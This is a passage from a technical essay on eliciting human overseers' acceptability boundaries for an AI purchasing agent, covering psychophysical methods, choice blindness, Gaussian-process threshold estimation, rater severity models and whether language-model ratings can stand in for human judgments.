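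Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences, with two exceptions. The first is non-attitudes, where the randomness can't reveal a preference because the person doesn't have one. The second is variation that follows something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order of the options.

Non-attitudes are fairly easy to rule out for a spending limit. Even an overseer with a real limit could change answers at $64, so the test should use prices far from the boundary. The overseer in the example would give the "wrong" answer only about once in 400 questions at $8 or $512. Someone who answered at random would have less than a one in a thousand chance of accepting five purchases at $8 and rejecting five at $512. These ten questions can also serve as catch questions.

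The test could still miss a person who has firm views about $8 and $512 but none about the amounts in between. Their answers might fit a response curve with a large spread, and the 50% point would then be the middle of a gray area. An estimate of the spread is worth reporting with the boundary because it shows how wide that area is.

Spending is probably a favorable case because people have a lifetime of experience with prices. An overseer may have no view on how many log files an agent should read before asking. If the test shows this, more questions won't help. It would be better to explain what is at stake, or to let the overseer answer "no opinion" and have the agent follow a cautious default.

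#### The answer can depend on the method

Irrelevant variation is harder to deal with, because each way of asking may produce a good curve with a different boundary. Lemli and Landy (2025) demonstrated this in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* with pairs of cancer treatment programs. One program saved more patients but left them with an unpleasant symptom, and the other saved fewer but removed the symptom.

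In their second study, 138 students judged nine such pairs in two sessions at least 13 days apart. In one session they chose the more ethical program or rated both. In the other, one program's survival rate was missing, and they filled in the rate that would make the two equally ethical. For example, if they gave the more effective program a rate lower than its actual one, that counted as preferring it. Students preferred the more effective program 59% of the time when they filled in a number, but 44% of the time when they chose or rated.

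Depending on the pair, 24% to 33% of answers switched in the direction the researchers had predicted, and 13% to 22% switched the other way. If the students had merely been inconsistent, the two rates should have been about equal. The difference is the effect of the method, and asking more questions in the same way wouldn't remove it.

Filling in a number resembles stating a limit, while choosing or rating is more like judging example purchases. If the odds of a rejection differed by as much between stating a limit and judging purchases, the overseer's $64 boundary would appear at about $52 or $79. This conversion is very rough, since the treatments involve a trade-off between two goods and spending has only one price. But it supports using a stated limit only as a starting point. The best format is probably the one the agent will use in practice, where the overseer accepts or rejects one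 purchase at a time.

Showing purchases side by side could also change the answers. In Lemli and Landy's third study, people rated the more effective programs as more ethical when they saw both programs together, but not when they saw them one at a time. This result is less secure because the researchers excluded about half of the participants for failing a comprehension check.

#### People may not notice that an answer isn't theirs

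*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to distrust checking an estimate by asking the overseer whether it looks right. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After some choices, a new page showed them the response they had selected and asked them to explain why, but four times per person it secretly showed the response they had rejected.

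Participants failed to point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants never pointed one out. Some wrote detailed praise for the response they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In earlier experiments, people missed 87% of swaps between photographs of faces and at least half of the swaps in their answers to moral questions.

The participants may still have had a preference when they chose. They saw only one response on the second page and may have forgotten which one they had picked, especially as the texts were unfamiliar and little depended on the choice. Some of their explanations fitted the response they had originally selected. Testing whether the preferences were stable would require showing participants the same pairs again.

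The result suggests that an overseer might agree to a limit of $90 just because the screen presents it as theirs. Wu also cites experiments in which people who were given a false report of their earlier choices chose differently later, so the check could move the boundary. Asking about a few new purchases near the estimate is safer, because the overseer then has to make a judgment instead of approving one.

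### Which changes should count?

If an overseer's limit was $64 in March and is $128 in June, the agent needs to know whether to follow the new limit. The overseer may have thought it over and raised the limit, or may have been tired or distracted on one of the two occasions.

Most changes in the dilemma study don't seem to have come from reasoning. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked participants whether they had changed their minds about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and 16% said they had. They accounted for less than a fifth of all changed ratings. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their ratings. The researchers caution that people are often wrong about why they change their minds, so reasoning could account for more of the changes.

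People's choices alone may not show whether to trust their later answers. Keswani and colleagues' participants began to rely on fewer facts, which could have been a sign of tiredness or of a clearer sense of what mattered. The first would be a reason to ignore their later answers and the second a reason to prefer them, but both explanations predict the same choices. The researchers conclude that methods for learning people's preferences should also collect their reasons.

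What to do about a change also depends on why the overseer's judgment matters in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people whose ratings train language models:

- **Extension:** they stand in for the system's designers and try to answer as the designers would. OpenAI described its raters this way in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF.
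- **Evidence:** their judgments help to establish a fact, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive.
- **Authority:** they have standing to decide, so their answer counts because of who they are.

The same roles apply to spending limits, and a changed answer means something different in each. An employee who approves purchases on behalf of a finance director is meant to apply the director's judgment. If the employee becomes more lenient and the director hasn't, the change is an error. Asking the director about some of the same purchases would reveal it.

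A fraud analyst's judgments about which purchases look suspicious are evidence about a fact, namely which purchases are fraudulent, so it makes sense to average them over several days. A later judgment deserves more weight only if the analyst has learned something in the meantime, such as which earlier purchases turned out to be fraudulent.

People have authority over how an agent spends their own money, so they can raise its limit without giving a reason, and nobody can call the new limit incorrect. But a change in the average of their answers isn't necessarily a decision to change the limit. If the estimated limit rises because they approved a few purchases in a hurry, following it would attribute to them a decision they didn't make.

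The simplest way to find out is for the agent to show the overseer two similarly priced purchases that the overseer judged differently, and ask whether they should be treated alike. The agent should withhold the earlier answers because of choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they are told they made even when they chose otherwise. The overseer may point to a relevant difference between the items, in which case the answers never conflicted.

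If asking isn't practical, a shift that persists is some evidence of a real change. With 20 judgments on each of five days before and five days after, and a day-to-day variation of half a doubling, a lasting change from $64 to $128 would be statistically detectable about 80% of the time. That takes 200 judgments, so the agent will usually have to act before it can be sure. It seems sensible to apply a stricter limit immediately, since a mistake would only lead to a few unnecessary questions, but to wait for the overseer's explicit agreement before applying a looser one.

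## What if acceptability depends on several things at once?

An overseer who accepts one $60 purchase and rejects another may have noticed that the second item couldn't be returned. Whether a purchase is acceptable depends on more than its price, and many other kinds of behavior have no price. To measure those, someone first has to build a severity scale, which also requires human judgments. Varying several features together requires even more judgments, sometimes far more than any person could give.

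### Building a scale where none exists

Deception, intrusiveness and risk have no standard unit like dollars. The quickest way to put actions in order is to have people rate each one, say from 1 to 7 for intrusiveness, so ten actions take only ten ratings per person. But the points on a rating scale, like levels of AI autonomy, may not be equally far apart.

Paired comparisons produce a scale with a unit. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the method in 1927 and soon applied it to attitudes, for example by having people compare statements about capital punishment. Thurstone assumed that each item produces a feeling of some average strength plus random noise. The further apart two items are, the more consistently people pick the same one. In the simplest version, where the noise is normal, independent and equally large for every item, the distance between actions i and j is

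S_i − S_j = z(p_ij)

Here p_ij is the share of comparisons in which people call i the worse action, and z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The unit is the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison.

Suppose people call reading private messages worse than deleting an old record in 84% of comparisons, and deleting the record worse than posting a public update in 69%. Those percentages correspond to distances of 1.0 and 0.5 units, so reading messages should be 1.5 units worse than posting, and people should call it worse in 93% of comparisons. If the actual figure were 75%, the three actions would not fit on one line, perhaps because people weigh privacy and permanent loss separately.

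Ratings don't provide a way to check whether the distances between actions add up. Paired comparisons do, but ten actions make 45 pairs, so comparing each pair ten times takes 450 judgments before anyone has measured a boundary. Comparing only neighboring actions would take 90 judgments, but would not show whether the distances add up.

#### A ruler made of judgments

Measuring people's judgments on a scale built from people's judgments is only partly circular. Comparisons give only the order and spacing of the actions, so placing the boundary among them still takes accept-or-reject answers.

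An individual overseer may not share the order of a scale built from a group's comparisons. If the group ranks reading someone's messages above posting publicly, an overseer who doesn't mind an agent reading their messages but hates public posts would accept the higher action and reject the lower one. A response curve fitted to their answers would have a large spread, which would look like inconsistency even if they answered the same way every time.

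An overseer who builds their own scale avoids this problem, but a boundary at 1.2 may then fall between different actions for different overseers. The scale's unit also depends on how carefully people compare actions. If careless answers double the noise, every distance on the scale halves, although the actions are the same. Reporting the boundary as a pair of actions is therefore safer than reporting it as a number. For example, the overseer might accept deleting a duplicate file but reject deleting the only copy.

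#### Wording changes two things at once

Suppose a tester raises the level of deception by replacing "let the seller believe there was a cheaper offer" with "lied to the seller about a cheaper offer". The agent now makes a false statement instead of staying silent, but "lied" is also a more loaded word. If the overseer rejects only the second version, the tester can't tell which change caused the rejection. Writing each level in both neutral and loaded words would separate the two effects, but would double the number of judgments.

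Researchers who work with images have much better control. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a picture can change before people notice. Software adjusted the pixels to shift one component of a neural network's response by a set amount while holding the others constant. The typical error was at most a quarter of the step between neighboring levels. Nobody can adjust a sentence that precisely, but a tester could have people rate each description on the features that were supposed to stay constant, to check whether they did.

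### Whose money, and can the purchase be undone?

Suppose the $64 boundary applies when the item is refundable and the overseer is paying. If the sale is final, the boundary halves to $32. If the money belongs to the overseer's employer, it also halves to $32. The simplest guess for a final sale with the employer's money is that both effects apply in full, halving the boundary twice to $16.

That guess could be badly wrong. A mistake with the employer's money is a nuisance if the purchase is refundable, but the overseer would have to explain it if the purchase is final. If the true boundary for final purchases with the employer's money is $4, the overseer would reject 98% of them at $16. Statisticians say that two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other.

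Testing all four combinations doesn't help if the model still only adds the effects together. With equal numbers of judgments in each combination, the best additive fit would put the boundaries at roughly $91, $23, $23 and $6, when they are $64, $32, $32 and $4. Each estimate is off by half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4, and the limit is too loose where the overseer is strictest. Adding one parameter for the interaction would fix this.

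An additive model can require far fewer judgments than measuring every combination of features separately. Suppose 20 well-placed judgments locate one boundary precisely enough. Measuring each combination of k yes-or-no features then takes 20 × 2^k judgments, while an additive model takes about 20 × (k + 1) for the same average precision, if the spread is known and the same everywhere. For two features, the additive model reduces the total from 80 judgments to 60, which hardly justifies the risk of assuming additivity. For ten features, it reduces the total from 20,480 to 220. Allowing every pair of the ten features to interact would add 45 parameters and raise the additive model's total to 1,120 judgments.

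#### Graded features

The numbers grow even faster when the other features, such as the length of the refund period, are graded too. With ten steps per feature, a grid of d features has 10^d cells. Each combination of the other features has one point on the price scale where acceptance ends, so the boundary crosses on the order of 10^(d − 1) cells. An additive linear model has only d + 1 parameters, one weight for each feature and a constant.

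| Features varied, including price | Crossings to locate | Judgments at 20 per crossing | Parameters in an additive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 3 |
| 3 | 100 | 2,000 | 4 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 7 |

At six seconds each, 2,000 judgments take more than three hours. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, say this exponential growth makes a complete exploration impossible when there are many features. The problem is usually called the curse of dimensionality.

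#### One feature at a time

Kamao and colleagues limited the number of trials by starting from a reference image and moving away from it in one direction at a time. They tested 18 directions at three distances from the center of vision, for a total of 54 conditions. Each condition had its own staircase of 25 trials, so each of the eight participants completed 1,350 trials over two days. With this design, doubling the number of directions only doubles the number of trials.

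The equivalent test for an overseer starts from a plainly acceptable purchase and gradually changes one feature until the overseer objects. This would show how much each feature matters alone, but no staircase changes two features at once. In the example, the test would find the $64 boundary and both $32 boundaries but miss the $4 one. Each estimate would also be rough, since 25 forced-choice answers carry about as much information as nine ideal accept-or-reject answers.

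### Gaussian processes

Gaussian-process methods don't assume that effects add up, and they don't treat every combination as a separate problem either. They assume that similar purchases get similar reactions, so that each answer is also evidence about nearby purchases. Owen, Browder and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive nonparametric psychophysics*, developed this approach for locating thresholds and released it as a free software package, AEPsych. For the purchasing agent, it would work as follows:

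1. Give every possible purchase x an unknown score f(x), which is higher for more objectionable purchases. Before any answers, assume a normal distribution for the scores, with a high correlation between similar purchases and a low one between dissimilar purchases. This is the prior over smooth surfaces.
2. Connect the scores to answers with P(reject | x) = Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the classification likelihood. The boundary is the surface where f(x) = 0, because Φ(0) is 50%.
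3. Ask a few questions spread evenly over the space, then use Bayes' rule to update the scores. The result is an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every purchase, including those nobody has asked about.
4. Choose a question that will reduce the uncertainty about where the surface crosses 50%.
5. Add the answer and repeat from the update.

The correlation in the first step usually comes from a formula such as exp(−h²/(2ℓ²)), where h is the distance between two purchases. The length scale, ℓ, sets how far one answer's influence reaches. If ℓ is two doublings, the correlation between scores is 0.88 for purchases of $64 and $128, but only 0.14 for purchases of $64 and $1,024. Owen and colleagues estimated ℓ from the data, but ruled out values much below a tenth of the scale or above its whole length.

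A simple rule for the fourth step, the straddle, picks the purchase with the highest value of 1.96σ − |μ|. It favors purchases that are close to the boundary, uncertain, or both. These three candidates are invented:

| Candidate | μ | σ | Chance that it is on the acceptable side | Straddle value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $55, refundable, own money | −0.2 | 0.2 | 84% | 0.19 |
| $20, final sale, employer's money | −0.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 1.46 |
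| $2, refundable, own money | −3.0 | 0.8 | over 99.9% | −1.43 |

The next question would be about the $20 purchase. The $55 purchase is probably closer to the boundary, but earlier answers have already covered that region well.

#### Does it work with few answers?

Owen and colleagues tested the method on simulated observers judging stimuli that varied in two features, such as the pitch and loudness of a tone, with 150 trials per run. They say a fixed list of questions would need thousands of trials to do the same. In some cases, questions chosen to locate the threshold took fewer than 50 trials to match the accuracy of 150 trials chosen to map the whole response surface.

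The flexible model did much better than an additive one overall, and in one run with interacting features the additive model found no threshold at all. The additive model did worse partly because too many of its questions fell at the edges of the space. When the researchers scored only the interior of the hearing tests, the gap between the models was much smaller. The additive model was also the best for a type of hearing in which the threshold is nearly the same at every pitch. Likewise, if an overseer's limit barely depends on the refund period, a simple model will show that sooner.

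Choosing good questions gets harder as features are added. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) compared seven adaptive rules with questions spread evenly over the space in advance. With two features, all seven rules beat the even spread. With eight, the straddle and two other short-sighted rules did worse than it because they kept choosing extreme cases. In a test with six features, one of these rules placed 99% of its questions near an edge.

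The best rules calculated how each possible answer would change the estimates across the whole space, much as the psi method does for a single response curve. They took about a second per question, which is fast enough for an interview. Letham and colleagues also had one of the researchers answer 1,000 questions about faint moving patterns. They used these answers to build a simulated observer with six features, and the ranking of the rules was similar.

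#### Keeping the response curve

A compromise is to keep the familiar curve along the price scale and let only its boundary and spread vary with the other features:

P(reject) = F((x − a(c))/s(c))

Here c stands for everything except price, and a(c) and s(c) change smoothly. *A Semi-Parametric Model for Decision Making in High-Dimensional Sensory Discrimination Tasks* (Keeley, Letham and colleagues, 2023) uses Gaussian processes for both. In simulations with two and eight features, this approach needed fewer answers than a fully flexible surface. On real answers from five people, one with 3,000 trials and four with about 200 to 500, some version of the approach always predicted the held-out answers best. The researchers expect the flexible surface to catch up with much more data.

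Even with this model, evenly spread questions often did as well as adaptive ones when there were eight features. So a tester studying many features could write all the questions in advance and lose little. When price is the only feature, however, evenly spread questions yield only 18% of the ideal information.

This model suits spending limits because it still gives a boundary in dollars for every kind of purchase. Neural networks are an alternative to Gaussian processes. In *NEST* (2024), a neural network matched or outperformed the best of the methods that Owen and colleagues had tested.

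#### The largest human test

*Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* used the AEPsych software to measure how well people can tell colors apart. Participants saw three objects and picked the one with a different color. The reference color and the odd one each varied along two dimensions, for a total of four. Each of the eight participants completed 6,000 trials for the main measurement, including 5,100 that AEPsych chose adaptively. A final model assumed that the precision of color vision changes smoothly from one color to the next.

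The researchers checked the result against another 6,000 trials per person, which measured 25 thresholds separately. The model's thresholds had an average correlation of 0.84 with these measurements and were not clearly too high or too low overall. With 6,000 trials per person, the model had therefore mapped the whole space about as accurately as a conventional method measured 25 points in it. A follow-up, *Comprehensive Characterization of Color Discrimination Thresholds in Deuteranopes*, used 7,500 trials for each of two people with a form of color blindness.

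The model consistently put low thresholds slightly too high and high ones slightly too low. Smoothing tends to do this because it pulls each estimate towards its neighbors. For an overseer, a low boundary is a strict one, so the same error would make the limits too loose where the overseer is most cautious.

No overseer would answer 6,000 questions, which would take ten hours at six seconds each. Fewer should be enough for a spending limit, because it doesn't need laboratory precision and accept-or-reject answers should carry more information than the forced choices in the color test. But people's reactions to purchases may also be less smooth than their color vision. Cutting a refund period from 30 days to 29 changes little, but cutting it from one day to none could matter a great deal. A jump like that is better handled as a yes-or-no feature, such as whether the purchase can be refunded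 at all. Two such features make four combinations, and running an ordinary staircase on price for each, with 20 judgments apiece, would detect the interaction and be simpler than a Gaussian process.

### When both too little and too much are unacceptable

An assistant can ask for confirmation too often or too rarely. Suppose the scale is the number of actions the assistant takes between requests, from 1 to 1,024, and the overseer finds anything below about 4 annoying and anything above about 64 reckless. Rejections are then common at both ends and rare in the middle, so there are two boundaries. Chopin and colleagues mention a similar curve for judgments of whether two events happened at the same time.

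As with the $4 headphones that looked like a fake, an ordinary staircase either finds only the upper boundary or gets stuck at the bottom. A reversed staircase, which raises the number after a rejection, finds the lower boundary when it starts at 1 or 16 but gets stuck at the top when it starts at 1,024. So finding both boundaries takes two staircases with opposite rules, and both should start at a number the overseer accepts.

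There may be no acceptable number of actions. If the two complaints arise independently, each with a spread of half a doubling, the boundaries must be at least 0.88 doublings apart for any number to be acceptable half the time. With boundaries at 16 and 22 actions, the overseer would reject each option at least 61% of the time. An ordinary staircase would drift to the bottom of the scale, and its result would give no information about either complaint.

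Letting the overseer answer "too often", "about right" or "too rarely" is much easier. Along the scale, "too rarely" becomes steadily more likely and "too often" less likely, so each boundary has its own curve that never reverses direction. The answers also show which way to move next, and about 40 judgments should locate both boundaries as precisely as 20 locate one.

If only accept-or-reject answers are available, a Gaussian process can fit a curve that goes down and up again, as long as the curve isn't constrained to rise. Owen and colleagues tried their model with and without that constraint and found little difference after about the first 25 trials, so leaving it out is a precaution with little downside. The compromise model of Keeley and colleagues doesn't have this option, because its curve along the main scale always rises.

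### Features that nobody varied

Suppose every test purchase came from a well-known shop, and the agent then finds a $23 item from a seller who wants a copy of the overseer's passport. The fitted curve gives a 5% chance of rejection because it uses only price. A Gaussian process becomes less certain far from the purchases it has data on, but only along the features in the model. If the passport request isn't one of those features, the model can't distinguish this purchase from dozens the overseer accepted. More judgments of ordinary purchases would only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong estimate.

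DiMattina and Zhang describe the same problem for nerve cells. A stimulus that produces the strongest response along the tested features may be a peak, where changing any untested feature weakens the response. It may also lie on a ridge, where changing an untested feature makes no difference, or on a saddle, where changing it strengthens the response. Varying only the tested features can't show which. The passport is like a change away from a peak, and the color of the wrapping paper is probably like a move along a ridge.

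Letting incidental features vary at random is safer than holding them constant. If the boundary is $32 for the half of test purchases that have some unrecorded feature and $128 for the half that don't, the overall boundary is still $64. But the overseer now looks less consistent, and the calculated cautious limit falls from $23 to about $15. The extra caution is appropriate because the agent can't tell the two kinds of purchase apart.

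A tester can also screen for important features with about one question each. The overseer rejects only 2% of ordinary $16 purchases, so the tester can describe a $16 purchase with one unusual detail, such as payment by gift card, an automatically renewing subscription, or a seller who asks for a passport. A rejection almost certainly means that the detail matters, and a follow-up question can confirm it. An acceptance is weaker evidence that the detail doesn't matter, because the overseer would still accept the purchase half the time if the detail lowered the boundary from $64 to $16. Asking the overseer to explain a rejection may reveal other details to test.

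AI models could help propose the cases. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) generated 1,678 pictures of faces whose expressions were ambiguous to a neural network, and 66 people then judged them in 22,450 trials. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human* (2025) had applied the same idea to other images, and people disagreed about what they saw. A language model could similarly describe purchases that it predicts will divide opinion, including details that the tester hadn't considered. It would still miss any detail that it didn't identify as important.

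Any list of features will miss some. If 60 randomly chosen purchases from the agent's log contain nothing new, up to 5% of its purchases could still have an untested feature, at 95% confidence. An agent that buys 20 things a week could make one such purchase every week. The measured limit shouldn't apply to those purchases, and the agent should stop and ask about anything unfamiliar, even if it costs only $5.

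## How many overseers, and how many judgments from each?

A purchasing agent often answers to more than one person. A company may give the same agent to all its staff, or a developer may sell one to thousands of customers. The choice of whom to ask and how many questions to ask each person depends on whether the goal is to find one person's boundary, the average boundary of a group, or the distribution of boundaries across the group.

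Suppose people's boundaries follow a bell curve on the doubling scale, centered at $64 with a standard deviation v of 1.5 doublings. This is a moderate assumption, since the limits people stated in the YouGov survey imply a v of a little over two doublings. Someone who knew this curve exactly but had never asked a particular overseer anything could say only that the overseer's boundary is probably between $8 and $490. Twenty ideal answers from an overseer with a $64 boundary would narrow the range to $47–$87. So when the limit is for one person, nearly all the questions should go to that person.

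### More people or more answers?

The average of a group is a different matter. If J people give N ideally placed answers in total, divided equally among them, the variance of the estimated average is

v²/J + 4s²/N

This is the formula for spreading one overseer's judgments over several days, with people in place of days. The first term now reflects chance variation in who is on the panel. The table shows four ways to collect 400 answers when the spread s is half a doubling.

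| People | Answers from each | Standard deviation of the estimate, in doublings | 95% range for a $64 average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 1.50 | $8 to $490 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.48 | $33 to $122 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.24 | $46 to $89 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.175 | $50 to $81 |

The error with ten people can't fall below 0.47, however many questions they answer. The last row is somewhat optimistic, because each person's first few questions are used to find the boundary and can't all fall on it. But even if the answers carried only half as much information as ideal ones, the error for 80 people would rise only to 0.18.

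Bias is more dangerous with short series. If everybody's staircase starts at $1 and stops after five questions, every estimate will be too low, and adding people won't correct this. Researchers should therefore vary the starting point from person to person and fit a single model to all the answers.

Recruiting and instructing each new person also takes effort. If that effort equals c judgments per person, the earlier formula for session length gives (2s/v) · √c judgments from each. When c is 50 (five minutes at six seconds per judgment), that is about five judgments per person.

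Estimating the distribution of boundaries takes the most people. On the bell curve above, 9% of people have a boundary below $16. A panel of 80 would include about seven of them, and seven out of 80 is compatible with a true share from 4% to 17%. Each person also has to answer more than one question, because one answer per person can't show whether the panel members disagree with each other or are each undecided.

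### More raters or more items?

People who build datasets for evaluating AI can pay for only a fixed number of ratings, so they face a similar choice between having more people rate each item and having more items rated. Some published results favor more raters per item, and others favor more items.

Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, simulated comparisons between two AI models, one designed to match human raters slightly less well. When the comparison used the whole distribution of human answers, 1,000 ratings or fewer were generally enough to detect the difference, as long as more than ten people rated each item. When it used only the most common answer, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five datasets. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024)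 also found cases where as many as 100 ratings per item were worthwhile.

By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of AI systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each on half as many documents. When the goal was broad coverage, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also favored more items at all 15 budgets it simulated.

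The studies had different goals, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Collecting many ratings of one item shows how opinion divides on it, while spreading ratings across many items shows how a system performs in general. None of the studies located a boundary, so they offer only an analogy for spending limits.

The choice of products affects the estimate of a spending limit because two products at the same price can differ in how objectionable they are. Suppose this variation between products has a standard deviation of half a doubling. If all 80 people judge the same five products at various prices, the error of the average rises from 0.175 to 0.28 doublings. If each person judges a different set of five, the error stays at about 0.18. The second plan requires more product descriptions but the same number of judgments.

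Evaluations can also look more reliable than they are if they ignore who gave each rating. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which the same people rated batches of 20 online comments. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings when the simulation kept these batches together, but 500 appeared to be enough when it didn't. The v²/J term has the same origin, because 400 answers from ten people still reflect only ten people's views.

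### Letting people's curves inform one another

Rouder and Mehrvarz propose a hierarchical model, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group average. It gives each person their own threshold but makes all the response curves equally steep, and it estimates the center and width of the group's distribution from everybody's answers.

One test simulated 50 people who had to identify a briefly flashed target, with a typical threshold of about 34 milliseconds. Each person had 30 usable staircase trials. Averaging the durations on those trials estimated each person's threshold with a typical error of 5.0 milliseconds, and the hierarchical model reduced this to 4.1.

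They also reanalyzed an experiment in which 300 people completed 64 trials on each of four tasks. The original researchers had estimated each threshold from a staircase's last four reversals. By that measure, the abilities to compare circle sizes and line lengths correlated at only 0.11. With the hierarchical model, the correlation was 0.79. Some of the improvement came from using more of the data, since averaging all the trials after the first ten also raised the correlation considerably. When many overseers each complete a short staircase, it is therefore better not to rely on a handful of reversals.

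Rouder and Mehrvarz say that so few trials were enough mainly because people differ a lot, so even rough measurements can tell them apart. Sharing information between people, they say, helped only a little. In their simulations, the threshold at the 90th percentile was about twice the one at the 10th. For overseers with v at 1.5 doublings, the ratio would be about 14.

A simple formula shows how little sharing would help with the boundary itself. If a person gives n ideal answers, their own data should get a weight of

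v² / (v² + 4s²/n)

and the group average gets the rest. With five answers the weight is 0.92, so an overseer whose answers point to $4 would get an estimate of $5. The typical error falls only from 0.45 to 0.43 doublings. If v were a quarter of a doubling, the weight would be 0.24 and the group would matter much more.

Sharing should help more with the spread. Five answers give almost no information about one person's spread, but 400 answers from 80 people could give a usable estimate of a common spread, and with it a cautious limit for everybody. But people may not have the same spread. In one of the reanalyzed tasks, some participants barely improved as the difference between two tones grew, which made the fitted curve too flat for the others. Among overseers, the risk is greatest for someone less consistent than the rest. If that person's spread is twice the common value, they will reject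 19% of purchases at the $23 cautious limit instead of 5%.

### Strict and lenient raters

Different people often judge different cases. A purchase that only strict people have seen will then look worse than it should. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, corrects for this by estimating the cases and the raters together. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to judgments of hate speech. For two neighboring answers on a scale, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is

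log(P(higher answer) / P(lower answer)) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much hatefulness a particular survey question requires, α is the rater's severity, and τ is the extra amount needed to move from the lower answer to the higher one.

The word "severity" is misleading in this model, because a rater with higher severity has a higher bar for calling a comment hateful and so flags fewer comments. Most people would call that rater lenient. For accept-or-reject answers about spending, the model reduces to the logistic response curve, and the severity α is how far a person's boundary lies above the group's, in units of s. If s is half a doubling, an overseer with a severity of +1 has a boundary of $91 when the group's is $64.

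Sachdeva and Boudol started from 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions ranged from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. They then gave the same questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

All nine models had lower severity than the median person, meaning they flagged comments more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. If zero represents a typical person and the same gaps applied to spending, the models' boundaries would range from $60 down to $41, compared with $64 for the typical person. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher severity (a correlation of 0.52), closer to that of people. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may now be smaller.

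The gap depended on the question, which makes it harder to correct than a constant gap. The models were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech" and less likely to label a comment as dehumanizing or as calling for violence or genocide. Models and people agreed that one comment describing violence against disabled people was violent, but 75% of people also labeled it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models.

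"Strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree", but on the three most extreme questions the steps between the models' answers were out of order. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence question, so their agreement didn't show that the scale was working. People had trouble with the genocide scale too, and the collection's creators had reduced it to two answers. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to flag comments. The models' severity also depended on which group a comment targeted.

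Despite all this, the models ranked the comments much as people did. A scale built entirely from model ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human one. This suggests that models could rank actions by severity, which otherwise takes hundreds of comparisons, and people could then judge where on that scale actions stop being acceptable.

### Can model ratings replace human answers?

Asking many models instead of one doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested how well 32 models could reproduce the way large groups of people divided in their answers to three tasks about what follows from a statement. Together, the models did about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people on the three tasks. The researchers project that adding any number of similar models would raise these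 figures to no more than 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

Checking whether a model is a good substitute also takes human judgments. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for such a check, and its experiments used three human annotations per item. At that rate, 100 items take 300 judgments, enough to measure the boundaries of 15 overseers directly with 20 questions each. The check would be worth doing only if the model then replaced a great many human judgments.

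A more basic limit applies near the boundary. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) calculates how often to ask people for ratings when a cheap model can also rate each item and the goal is to estimate the average rating. If a human rating costs h and a model rating costs g, the model is useless once its mean squared error exceeds h/(h + g) times the variance of the human ratings. That fraction is close to one when human ratings cost far more than model ratings.

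At $64, the overseer is equally likely to give either answer, so the answers have a variance of 0.25, and no prediction made in advance can have a smaller mean squared error than that. Even an excellent model therefore can't replace those answers. It could predict the answers at $4 or $1,000, but those provide very little information about where the boundary is.

Model ratings are more promising as a prior. *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* (Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the power prior and uses it to combine two experiments on judging speed by touch. The method raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0, which ignores those data, and 1, which gives them the same weight as new data. Model ratings could serve as the earlier data.

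Suppose 100 ideally placed model answers point to $32, and 20 ideally placed answers from the overseer point to $64. With a power of 1, the combined estimate is $36. With a power of 0.05, the 100 model answers count as five human answers, and the estimate is $56. Mezzetti and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with several powers to see how much the result depends on the power.

Discounting a biased prior reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. For a single overseer, it seems safer to follow the original QUEST by using the model ratings to choose the first few questions, then leaving the ratings out of the final estimate.

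### What divides people

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of AI harm on cases likely to cause disagreement. They had a language model rewrite thousands of requests to an AI system at eleven levels of harm, from benign to plainly harmful, and selected 150 of the rewritten requests, mostly from the middle of the range. Each of 100 Americans rated all 150 requests from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used the same ratings to study inconsistent raters.

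People disagreed most about requests written to be moderately to fairly harmful. One was a question about which objects appear most often in the academic literature on cases of self-harm. It could come from a researcher or from someone in danger.

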